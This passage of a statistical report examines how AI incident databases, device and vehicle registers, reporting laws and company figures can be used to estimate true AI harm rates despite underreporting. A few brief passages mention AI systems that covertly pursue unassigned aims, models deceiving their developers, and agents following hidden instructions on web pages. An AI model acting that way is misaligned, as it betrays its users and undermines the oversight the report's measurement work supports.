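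MAUDE has no reliable marker for AI either. An analyst has to match the reports with the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, then read the text to find out whether the AI component was involved, which is hard. For example, one entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a patient who had a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, allegedly because an AI-enabled navigation system misled the surgeon. The entry was new in mid-2026, three years after the operation.

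These registers resemble the HIV sources more than the news databases do. California records both collisions and miles driven, much as the London clinics recorded both positive tests and total tests. But the company that operates the car also files the report, whereas a clinic has no commercial reason to prefer a negative result. The registers cover only a few products, so the best data concern a small part of AI use. Nothing comparable exists for chatbots, voice-clone fraud or hiring software.

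### Reporting duties for AI developers

New laws could fill part of this gap, but in December 2026 they provide no public data that an analyst could use.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | What developers must report | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | None required |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Original start date August 2026; EU proposal to delay the rules it depends on | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | None required |
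| California, SB 53 | Applies since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | Individual reports confidential; yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | None required |

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has had the power to enforce this since August 2026. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

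Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. Mengesha and colleagues list this among the existing duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty would apply to almost nothing until then. Whether the duty is in effect makes little difference to an estimate of the incident rate, because the Act does not require authorities to pool the reports or make them public.

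California's SB 53 requires companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include death or injury resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over one, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report.

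Few incidents in the public databases would meet these definitions. Of the 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, 27 concern scams and impersonation, and 19 concern errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records. A fabricated court citation can make a lawyer's client lose the case, but it is not a catastrophic risk. Even complete reports under SB 53 would therefore help estimate only the rate of rare, extreme events.

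The list of jurisdictions also depends on the definition. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duties outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026, while Wei and Heim had already listed China and South Korea in November 2025. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report "illegal content" to the government. It is debatable whether this counts as incident reporting, because the duty depends on whether the content is illegal rather than whether it harms anyone.

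McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* why broader duties are politically difficult. McGregor points out that a public record of harm helps people sue the companies responsible, so a government that collects such records increases the liability of powerful firms. H.R. 9333, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and open a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reporting.

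These duties again correspond to the HIV register of diagnosed patients, to which clinics report under common rules. Epidemiologists can analyse that register, but the reports to the AI Office and to California are not available for outside researchers to analyse, and those researchers do not know how many reports there are.

### What companies publish about themselves

AI companies have records that outsiders lack, such as the number of conversations and their text. They publish some figures from these records, and each kind of figure helps estimate a different part of the identity.

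Usage figures, such as the number of weekly users or the share of users who discuss a particular subject, help to measure exposure, but they rarely count exactly what an estimate needs. A weekly total counts people who opened the product at least once. Calculating harm per conversation requires the number of conversations, and one person may have fifty in a week. Mengesha and colleagues had to combine user totals with web traffic shares and the proportion of users in the United States, then interpolate the missing months.

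OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish threat reports, which describe accounts they caught using their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. The reports show that certain kinds of misuse happen, but the number of cases depends on how hard the company looked. If a company hires more investigators and they find 30 percent of the misuse instead of 10 percent, its reported cases triple with no change in misuse. Attackers do not identify themselves and failed attacks usually leave no public trace, which is partly why Mengesha and colleagues could not determine a trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

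Transparency figures, such as the percentage of replies that break a safety rule, come closest to an incident rate. OpenAI's figures on conversations about self-harm are the best-known example. Each company chooses what to measure, which classifier to use, and whether and when to publish the result. As of May 2026, Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

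When harmful replies are rare, the choice of classifier has a large effect on the reported rate. If 1,000 of one million conversations contain a harmful reply, a classifier that detects 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless conversations produces 800 correct flags and 999 false ones. The company would report a rate of 0.18 percent, although the true rate is 0.10 percent. If engineers then halved the false flags, the reported rate would fall by 28 percent, to 0.13 percent, even though the replies had not changed. An outsider can correct for this only if the company publishes both the classifier's miss rate and its false-flag rate.

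Legal risk affects what companies record. McGregor notes that a detailed written account of a harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, so many companies collect user complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the AI Incident Database contains very few official responses from the companies involved. Wei and Heim note that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms do not always include a question about what the harm was.

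AI agents carry out tasks such as purchases or software changes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public incident databases usually lack an agent's activity logs and written reasoning. Without these records, an investigator may be unable to tell why an agent deleted a file: it could have made a mistake, followed a hidden instruction on a web page or done what its user asked.

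Insurers may eventually be able to check the companies' own figures, since they hold both claims and policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared incident database that would combine public cases with private data from policyholders. Most insured losses from AI agents now fall under general cyber or liability policies that do not mention AI, so they are hard to separate from other claims.

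Among the HIV sources, the London clinic records are the most similar to AI company data, because both come from organisations that see many people and know how many they have examined. But the clinics published a count for every stage, including the men who were not tested, and they all looked for the same infection. Some of the OpenAI percentages that Mengesha and colleagues used appear only in charts or relative to another model. To match the clinics, an AI company would have to publish the number of conversations, the number its classifier scanned, the number flagged and the number that human reviewers confirmed.

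### The missing survey

The HIV model also depends on surveys that tested people whether or not a clinic had seen them. An AI equivalent would draw a random sample of users, obtain their conversations with consent, and have independent raters judge the replies without knowing which company's model wrote them. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

Several surveys measure exposure. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32 percent of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share a year earlier. In another survey, from October 2025, 35 percent of adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. A spring 2025 survey of US teenagers found that 52 percent regularly used AI companions, chatbots designed for personal conversation, and that 12 percent did so for emotional support. The questions and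 age groups differ too much to combine the percentages directly, and respondents answered from memory. None of the surveys included a review of the AI tools' replies.

In safety tests, researchers pose as users, send a chatbot prepared messages and judge the replies themselves, so the company does not control the measurement. But because the researchers choose the messages, the failure rate in a test may differ from the rate in ordinary use. A chatbot that fails 30 of 100 difficult test conversations could fail far less often with real users, and nobody can calculate that rate without knowing how often they write such messages.

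Combining a survey with a safety test does not solve the problem, because the people in the survey did not have the conversations in the test. The HIV surveys avoided this gap because the same men were interviewed and tested. Without a similar link, anyone estimating AI incident rates this way has to assume that test conversations resemble real ones, and none of the sources in the table can be used to check that assumption.

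| Source | Who enters records | What counts | Delay | What it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors and human editors | Alleged harm or near harm | Weeks to years | All three factors multiplied together |
| OECD monitor | Software that reads news | Harm, with potential harm labelled separately | One to four days | All three factors multiplied together; press attention |
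| AIAAIC | Contributors and reviewers | Incidents and controversies | Varies | All three factors multiplied together, after removing controversies |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Software that classifies AI Incident Database entries | Same as its source | Later than its source | Severity of recorded incidents; no new incidents |
| California reports | Companies testing self-driving cars | Collisions, whatever the cause; test miles | Ten days for collisions, yearly for miles | Rate and exposure for one product |
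| Federal crash order | Vehicle makers and operators | Crashes with the system recently active | Days to about a month | Number of crashes; no exposure |
| Medical device reports | Manufacturers, hospitals, patients and doctors | Deaths, injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Usually up to 30 days after discovery | Lower end of the number of harms; no exposure |
| EU, California and New York duties | AI developers | Serious or catastrophic incidents | Hours to weeks, to authorities only | Nothing public yet |
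| Company usage figures | The company | Users or conversations | The company decides | Exposure |
| Company threat reports | The company's investigators | Misuse they detected | The company decides | Existence of misuse; number detected |
| Company transparency figures | The company's classifier | Replies that break its rules | The company decides | Rate, if the classifier's errors are known |
| Surveys of AI use | Respondents | Use they remember | Months | Exposure |
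| Safety tests | Independent researchers | Harmful replies to prepared messages | Weeks to months | Rate under test conditions |

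## Estimating how many incidents go unreported

Even if the exposure is known, an analyst with a count from a news-based database still has to separate the incident rate from the reporting probability. Statisticians have used a standard model for this problem in studies of crime, disease and road accidents.

The model has two steps. First, the number of incidents that happen follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. Its mean is λ × E, where λ is the incident rate and E is the exposure. Second, each incident reaches the source with probability p, independently of the others. It follows that

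reports ~ Poisson(λ × E × p)

unreported incidents ~ Poisson(λ × E × (1 − p))

In its second year, the invented chatbot from earlier had 25 million conversations, 10 incidents per million and a reporting probability of 8 percent. The model predicts 20 reports and 230 unreported incidents on average. With the same number of conversations, a chatbot with 100 incidents per million and a reporting probability of 0.8 percent would also produce 20 reports on average, as would one with 0.8 incidents per million and complete reporting. All three have the same probability of producing any given number of reports, so we could not tell them apart even with unlimited years of reports, because the data identify only λ × p, the incident rate multiplied by the reporting probability.

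A vague prior does not solve this. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) cites an earlier proof that a uniform prior on the reporting probability p, combined with a standard uninformative prior on the rate, gives an infinite posterior mean for the number of events. The uniform prior allows values of p arbitrarily close to zero, and as p shrinks, the implied number of events grows faster than its probability falls.

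Bradshaw and Blei faced the same ambiguity in reports of sexual assault at US colleges, which rose by nearly 50 percent between 2014 and 2018 while the number of students hardly changed. Either more assaults happened or more students reported them. Bradshaw and Blei took informative priors from national crime statistics, including a survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police. They concluded that reporting had improved, but this conclusion depends partly on the priors because the campus counts fit both explanations.

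### Tuberculosis in Brazil

*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2019) applies the model to tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil. Doctors there must report every case to the authorities, but the system still misses some. The World Health Organization had estimated that the system detected 91 percent of cases in 2012, 84 percent in 2013 and 87 percent in 2014.

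Stoner and colleagues turned these figures into a prior for the average reporting probability, centred on 88 percent with a 95 percent range from about 77 to 94 percent. As a precaution, they then widened the range to about 70 to 96 percent, which implies that the true number of cases is 1.04 to 1.44 times the recorded number. Using their model, they estimated that tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year.

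They also used regional characteristics to estimate how reporting varied. They assumed that unemployment, crowding and similar conditions could affect the number of cases, while the share of patients who started treatment within a day could affect only the reporting probability, because it indicates how well the local health service works. A case in a region with very slow treatment was about two-thirds as likely to be reported as a case in a region with very fast treatment.

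To test the effect of a wrong prior, Stoner and colleagues simulated data with known true counts. The model's 95 percent intervals remained reliable if the prior was either wide or roughly correct. With a narrow prior far from the truth, the intervals were also narrow and often missed the true counts. The simulations suggested that the original, narrower prior for Brazil would start to produce unreliable intervals if its centre was wrong by more than about 0.5 on the log-odds scale. That is the difference between a reporting probability of 88 percent and one of 82 percent.

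The usual checks of a model's fit would not reveal such an error, because a model with the wrong p can predict the recorded counts just as well if its λ is wrong in the opposite direction. In the Brazilian model, 99.6 percent of the recorded counts fell inside their 95 percent prediction intervals, but this does not show that its p is correct.

In one simulation, the prior put the average reporting probability at about 65 percent when the true value was 50 percent, and the data did correct part of this error. This can happen because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. As reporting approaches that limit, further improvements in the health service add fewer and fewer reports, and this flattening gives the model some information about the reporting probability. If only 1 percent of incidents are reported, there is almost no flattening to detect, so AI data would help much less.

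Using regional characteristics can also make the estimates worse. According to *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021), they can separate the reporting rate from the number of events only if the analyst knows in advance which way one of them affects reporting, or has one that affects reporting but not the number of events. When Stoner and colleagues deliberately assigned a reporting characteristic to the number of events and vice versa, the estimates were worse than with no characteristics at all. This mistake would be easy to make with AI data. For example, the size of a country's technology press affects reporting, but countries with a large technology press probably also use more AI.

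A few complete counts improved the estimates more than a tighter prior did. For AI, complete or nearly complete counts exist mainly for self-driving cars. Elsewhere, the prior would have to come from experts, who would have no equivalent of the World Health Organization's figures to start from.

### Why more reports hardly help

The effect of an uncertain reporting probability is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where division becomes subtraction:

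log rate = log reports − log exposure − log p

If the errors in these terms are independent, their variances add up. Suppose the exposure is known exactly and experts put p at 1 percent, with a 95 percent probability that it is within a factor of 10 either way, between 0.1 and 10 percent. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, which corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of ln p is 1.175 and its variance is 1.38.

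A Poisson count of n reports contributes a variance of about 1/n, so 100 reports contribute 0.01 to a total of 1.39. Over 99 percent of the total comes from p. With 10,000 reports, the total falls to 1.3802. The table gives the factor by which the 95 percent interval for the rate extends in either direction.

| 95% uncertainty about p | Rate, 100 reports | Rate, 10,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 1.02 |
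| Factor of 1.5 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| Factor of 3 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| Factor of 10 | 10.08 | 10.00 |

Increasing the number of reports from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the interval from a factor of 10.08 to a factor of 10.00. With only 100 reports, narrowing the uncertainty about p from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 shrinks the interval to a factor of 3.05.

Incidents also cluster, for instance when one scam campaign leads to several entries, so counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents varied 1.85 times as much as their Poisson model predicted. That much extra variation would raise the contribution of 100 reports from 0.01 to about 0.02, still far below 1.38.

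### The comparison with California's collision register

The one direct test on AI data is the comparison described earlier, in which Abraham and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the monthly counts in the AI Incident Database and in California's collision register. They also tested whether the database could show what stage a problem had reached, by using each source separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

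They report 85 months of overlap, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. They also give the register's monthly range as 0 to 22 collisions, but state elsewhere that it contains at least one in every month. These discrepancies make the exact percentages doubtful, although correcting them is unlikely to make such weak agreement strong.

The database and the register could not match in 46 of the 85 months. The database had no incidents in those months, so the method assigned them to the phase "no evidenced occurrence", which it never assigned to the register. In the other 39 months the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 matches expected by chance.

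In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the register fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the database's incident count rose slightly in the following months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to press coverage, though it was small enough to be chance. They point out that an expert who read the entries would have noticed Cruise's departure. The expert still could not have told how many collisions were missing.

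None of these statistics is a reporting probability. To estimate one, a researcher would have to match individual collisions with database entries. Abraham and colleagues did not do this, but their totals of 793 collision reports from the register and 75 incidents from the database give a rough upper limit. If each of the 75 incidents matched a different collision, the database would contain 9.5 percent of the collisions. The real share is lower, because the 75 include Teslas under human supervision, events outside California and a case about a navigation app during a wildfire.

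The limit applies to collisions of every kind, including those in which another driver hit a stationary self-driving car. If AI caused or contributed to only half of the 793 collisions, and all 75 entries matched collisions in that half, the limit would be 19 percent, and the database would still miss most of the events.

### Whether the result applies to chatbots and deepfakes

Harmful chatbot conversations are probably less likely to be reported than robotaxi collisions, but nobody has measured the difference. The chance of a report also depends on the type of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD monitor, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, and warns that these sources favour sudden, alarming events with legal consequences. A child who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot may never experience a single event that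 a journalist or court could record. Estimating how many such harms go unreported first requires deciding what counts as one incident.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected public posts on X about AI systems that appeared to scheme, that is, to covertly pursue aims their users had not given them. People who post such cases tend to understand the technology and be free to share their transcripts, while developers in companies are often bound by confidentiality. The study concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that how much higher is "impossible to determine" without the developers' internal monitoring data.

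It is unclear whether deepfakes are more or less likely to reach the database than incidents causing minor vehicle damage. A fake video of a head of state is meant to attract attention, so it may be more likely to be recorded. A cloned voice that tricks a pensioner into sending money may never become known outside the family. A single reporting probability for all deepfakes would therefore depend on the mix of cases, which is also unknown.

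Reporting may also differ between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, notes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. If incidents involving a famous chatbot are more likely to be reported than those involving an obscure one, using the same reporting probability p for both would overstate the famous chatbot's incident rate relative to the other's.

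A hierarchical model cannot estimate from the collision data alone how closely the reporting probability for chatbot incidents resembles that for robotaxi collisions. This depends on how much reporting probabilities vary between types of incident. Data on only one type provide no information about that variation, so the answer would come entirely from the prior. Researchers can still apply the design of the California test to other types of harm. They would find or create a nearly complete list of cases for one type, then check how many are in the database.

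### Whether the reports can reveal what is missing

Repeated reports of the same incident offer another possible source of information. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used them to study how quickly New Yorkers report fallen trees and similar problems. The first report shows that the problem exists. The number of further reports before an inspection then shows how readily people report it:

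reporting rate = further reports ÷ time between first report and inspection

Liu and colleagues add up both quantities over many incidents. If residents report each problem of a given type twice a week on average, few such problems will go unreported for a month. They found that some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others. They also proved that nobody can separate the reporting rate from the incident rate if the city throws away duplicate reports of the same incident.

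The AI Incident Database links every article about an incident to the same entry, so it keeps duplicate reports. Its 75 self-driving incidents had 565 articles, an average of 7.5 each. If articles arrived independently and at the same rate for every incident, the probability that an incident had at least one article, and so was reported, would be over 99.9 percent. But the register suggests that the database misses most collisions.

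The calculation fails because incidents differ greatly in how much attention they get, and because journalists follow one another's stories. A dramatic crash attracts dozens of articles while a minor one attracts none, so the articles about the first provide little information about the second. The method suits the tree data better because residents decide separately whether to call the city. A related method compares the incidents on two or more lists, and it also depends on how independent the lists are.

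Some statisticians try to infer p from how counts change over time. If each month's true count tends to resemble the previous month's, random under-reporting weakens the resemblance, and the amount of weakening indicates p. But *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows that a constant reporting probability can produce exactly the same pattern as a different form of month-to-month dependence. The estimate of p therefore depends on an assumption about how the true counts behave, and there is little basis for that assumption for AI incidents.

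### Delays and changing attention

So far we have treated p as constant, but recent incidents are less likely to be in a database because some have not been reported yet. Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was 1 day and the mean was 17 days, and 97.7 percent of the recorded incidents had a report within four months.

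Analysts can correct for this by dividing each recent month's count by the share of reports expected to have arrived, which is called nowcasting. If 20 percent of reports normally arrive by the end of the first month, a count of 4 incidents is corrected to 20. Abraham and colleagues limited the correction to this factor of five. Chance matters again when counts are this small. A count of 4 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 10, so the interval for the corrected figure runs from about 5 to 51.

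Nowcasting estimates how many incidents will eventually be reported. Incidents that are never reported are missing from the delay data, so the 97.7 percent describes how quickly known cases appeared and does not mean that the database contains nearly all deepfakes. Recent data also under-represent long delays, because the late reports have not arrived yet. Abraham and colleagues excluded records with delays of over five years, and a report may wait months before an editor adds it to the database.

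Public attention can change p over longer periods. Abraham and colleagues adjusted for it using Google searches for "deepfake". After controlling for a time trend and the popularity of deepfake software, an increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88 percent more deepfake incidents. The estimate is imprecise (p-value = 0.121), with a 95 percent interval, calculated from its standard error, from a 15 percent decrease to a fourfold increase.

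Such an adjustment may also remove part of the increase that the analyst wants to measure. Attention may lead contributors to find more cases, but a wave of real incidents also makes people search for the word, and it is hard to tell these effects apart. The substitute for exposure was also weak, because it was based on the stars that users of GitHub, a website for sharing software, had given to eight deepfake programs. Stars indicate interest in a program but do not show how many fake videos people made with it.

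Trout and colleagues describe two opposing trends in the AI Incident Database. As more people use AI, public attention grows and more incidents get reported. But as AI becomes routine, each incident is less newsworthy and so less likely to be reported. They suspect, but have not measured, that the second effect is larger. If they are right, incidents could be increasing even when the number of reports stays flat.

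### Errors in classification

Analysts have to sort incident records by type before they can count each type, and they increasingly use language models for this. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, built a Bayesian model that corrects for the resulting sorting errors. They wanted to compare incident data with the ranking of language model risks by experts at OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software security risks.

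They collected 6,639 classified records, of which 6,297 came from software vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC. Language models sorted the records into 20 categories. The correction depends on two error rates. Precision is the share of records placed in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of the records belonging there that the classifier finds. In simplified form,

true records = records placed in the category × precision ÷ recall

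With 100 records, a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 50 percent, the corrected number is 160. The full model gives precision and recall their own distributions and replaces the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which allows counts to vary more.

Precision ranged from 93 percent in the best categories to 13 percent in the worst. Correcting for low precision removes wrongly placed records, so it can only lower a count, and only correcting for low recall raises it. Lambros and Wilson incorrectly describe the correction for low precision as upward.

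They had no direct measurement of recall among the AIAAIC records for 16 of the 20 categories, so they gave it a Beta(1, 101) prior, which has a mean of about 1 percent. A uniform prior would become this distribution if the classifier were seen to miss 100 records out of 100, but nobody had observed that. The prior's 95 percent range is 0.03 to 3.6 percent, so used alone it multiplies a count by anything from 28 to about 4,000. The median multiplier is about 146, compared with 2 under a uniform prior.

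Like the tuberculosis prior, this prior largely determines the level of the estimate. A very wide prior at least shows the uncertainty, and most of the 90 percent credible intervals for the categories' ranks spanned ten or more places. Misinformation was an exception, ranking second with an interval from first to fifth, but its rank depends on the AIAAIC records, whose precision nobody had checked either. One reviewer made all 1,200 judgements used to test the classifier, so any errors in them would affect the whole model.

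Recall in this model is the chance that the classifier recognises a record already in the collection. It differs from the reporting probability because even a perfect classifier would miss an incident that nobody recorded. Lambros and Wilson call their corrected quantity the "true underlying rate", but it estimates how many recorded incidents belong to a category. Turning it into an incident rate would also require the reporting probability and the exposure.

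### Bounds instead of a prior

An analyst who does not trust any prior can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values compatible with the data and a few weak assumptions. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had been tested, *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) assumed little more than that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. Under these assumptions, between 0.1 and 51.7 percent of people in Illinois had been infected by 6 April 2020, and between 0.8 and 64.5 percent in New York.

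Confirmed cases easily gave lower bounds, but a credible and useful upper bound was much harder to find. Stronger assumptions narrow the range. For example, *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) narrowed it by assuming a limit on how strongly testing favoured infected people, but acknowledges that such limits make the result less credible.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes bounds for AI incident databases and notes that the bounds widen as the unreported share grows, but it does not calculate any. The invented chatbot, with 20 reports from 25 million conversations, can illustrate such bounds, ignoring chance variation in the reports.

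| Assumption about p | Incidents | Rate per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None, except at most one incident per conversation | 20 to 25 million | 0.8 to 1 million |
| At most 20% | 100 to 25 million | 4 to 1 million |
| Between 1% and 20% | 100 to 2,000 | 4 to 80 |

The lower bound requires all 20 reports to be genuine. An analyst could defend the second row if they regard 20 percent as a generous limit for robotaxi collisions and think chatbot harm is no easier to notice. The upper bound is useful only in the third row, where the analyst must also rule out a reporting probability below 1 percent. The collision data cannot justify ruling that out.

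Bounds work better for classification errors, because researchers can check a sample of the classifier's decisions. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives such bounds when a language model does the classifying. If a model confidently labels 2 percent of conversations harmful, and checks show that at least 80 percent of these labels are correct, then at least 1.6 percent of all conversations are harmful. If it confidently labels another 95 percent harmless, and at least 99.9 percent of those labels are correct, then at most 5.1 percent are harmful. The analyst can calculate both bounds without a prior for the true share.

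Bounds show more clearly than a prior how much of a result comes from the data. But they do not show which values inside the range are more plausible, and an evidence synthesis needs a probability distribution for each unknown. An analyst can turn the range from 1 to 20 percent into a prior, but has to choose its shape. A uniform prior on p gives a median of 10.5 percent, or 190 incidents, while a uniform prior on the logarithm of p gives a median of 4.5 percent, or 447 incidents. Reporting the bounds next to the posterior would let readers see the effect of that choice.

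An analyst can also use bounds to test a claim about a trend. The AI Incident Database's yearly total rose by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. If exposure doubled and the reporting probability changed by at most a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the incident rate in 2025 was between 0.52 and 1.17 times the rate in 2024, so it may have fallen or risen. To conclude that it fell, an analyst would need evidence that the reporting probability had not dropped by more than about 22 percent.

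## When sources share or copy their records

A single count cannot separate the incident rate from the reporting probability, but comparing several lists of the same incidents can help. If two groups of editors search independently, the number of incidents that both find helps estimate how many both missed. This method fails if the lists are dependent, meaning that an incident's presence in one list changes its chance of being in the other, or that the lists' errors are correlated. AI incident databases may be dependent because they use the same news, one copies entries from another, or a scandal increases reporting everywhere.

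### News, copying and scandals

There is good evidence that the databases draw on the same news. *From Incidents to Insights* describes the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC as collections of public reports, mainly from news and trade media. The OECD monitor also uses news articles. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) acknowledges that all three projects index similar public reports by different methods.

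A few outlets also supply many of the articles. *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* (2024) lists 143 reports in the AI Incident Database from the Guardian, 95 from The Verge, 94 from the New York Times and 71 from the Washington Post. An incident that the Guardian covers has a fair chance of entering all three databases, while one that no outlet covers has almost no chance of entering any of them.

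Copying means that an incident enters one list because it was on another. In the extreme case, the MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its entries from the AI Incident Database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both accept submissions from anyone. A contributor could therefore easily find a case in one and submit it to the other, though nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. An incident can also pass from a register to a news-based database, for instance when a journalist writes about a collision report.

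A scandal can raise the reporting probability of many incidents at once, even if no editor copies anything. *Analysing Multiple Epidemic Data Sources* (De Angelis and Presanis, 2018) describes a similar problem from the 2009 flu pandemic. Health officials in England counted visits to family doctors for flu-like illness, but government advice and media coverage strongly affected whether people with other infections went to the doctor. After a widely reported chatbot death, journalists may look for more cases, and contributors to every database may submit older ones.

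### The missing overlap figures

There appears to be no published count of how many incidents the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor have in common. *Whose Risks Count?* comes closest, because it merged records from all three that described the same incident. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined, and the other 6,129, more than two-thirds of the total, appeared only in the OECD monitor. These totals do not show how many of the 2,872 were also in the monitor, or how many were in both the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC.

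*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,705 entries from the same three collections: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor. The same incident can have several entries in this total.

To measure the overlap, researchers would have to match the records, and software can help. *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022) describes a matching tool that volunteers built for the AI Incident Database, partly to stop editors from accepting several copies of one incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of newer language models on 815 incidents and their 3,805 reports. Given a report's title and text, the best model placed the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent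 when it had only the title.

However, every report in that test belonged to an incident already in the database. Someone comparing two databases must also recognise when an incident in one has no counterpart in the other, which the test did not measure. The databases also divide events differently. *Whose Risks Count?* treated a harm and any later lawsuit over it as one incident, while the OECD monitor may list them separately.

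### The cost of ignoring dependence

Suppose two sources give equally precise estimates of the same rate, and an analyst averages them. If r is the correlation between their errors, then

variance of the average = variance of one estimate × (1 + r) ÷ 2

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and averaging halves the variance. If r is 0.8, averaging reduces the variance by only 10 percent, so the second source adds little information. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will also report an interval that is too narrow. The last column of the table shows how often that analyst's 95 percent interval would contain the true value if the errors follow a normal distribution.

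| Sources | Variance left if independent | Variance left if r = 0.8 | True coverage if r = 0.8 but the analyst assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| 3 | 33% | 87% | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 82% | 51% |

Adding sources makes the false confidence worse. At this correlation, the actual variance never falls below 80 percent of its original value, but the analyst's stated variance keeps shrinking towards zero.

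Most of the error in estimates from news-based databases comes from uncertainty about the reporting probability. Suppose an analyst knows the reporting probability of each of two databases only to within a factor of 10. If the two errors were independent, averaging the estimates on a logarithmic scale would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 5. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the uncertainty would still be a factor of about 9. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for AI databases.

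### Estimating the missing incidents from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second sample. If a quarter of the second sample has marks, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish. This method is called capture–recapture, and epidemiologists apply it to lists of people:

estimated total = entries on list A × entries on list B ÷ entries on both

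Suppose list A has 300 AI incidents, list B has 400, and they share 100. A quarter of B's incidents are also on A, so A probably contains a quarter of all incidents, which gives a total of 1,200. The two lists contain 600 different incidents between them, which would leave another 600 on neither. The 95 percent confidence interval for the total runs from about 1,030 to 1,370.

Suppose B's editors copied 60 of the shared incidents from A and would otherwise have missed them. Without copying, B would have 340 incidents and share 40 with A. The estimate would then be 300 × 340 ÷ 40 = 2,550, which is more than twice the original estimate and far outside its interval. If A's editors had copied the 60 from B instead, the estimate would be 2,400. Either way, copying inflates the overlap and makes the original estimate too low.

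Matching errors also change the estimate. If a researcher misses 20 of the 100 genuine matches, the estimate rises from 1,200 to 1,500. If the researcher instead finds all 100 but adds 20 false matches, it falls to 1,000.

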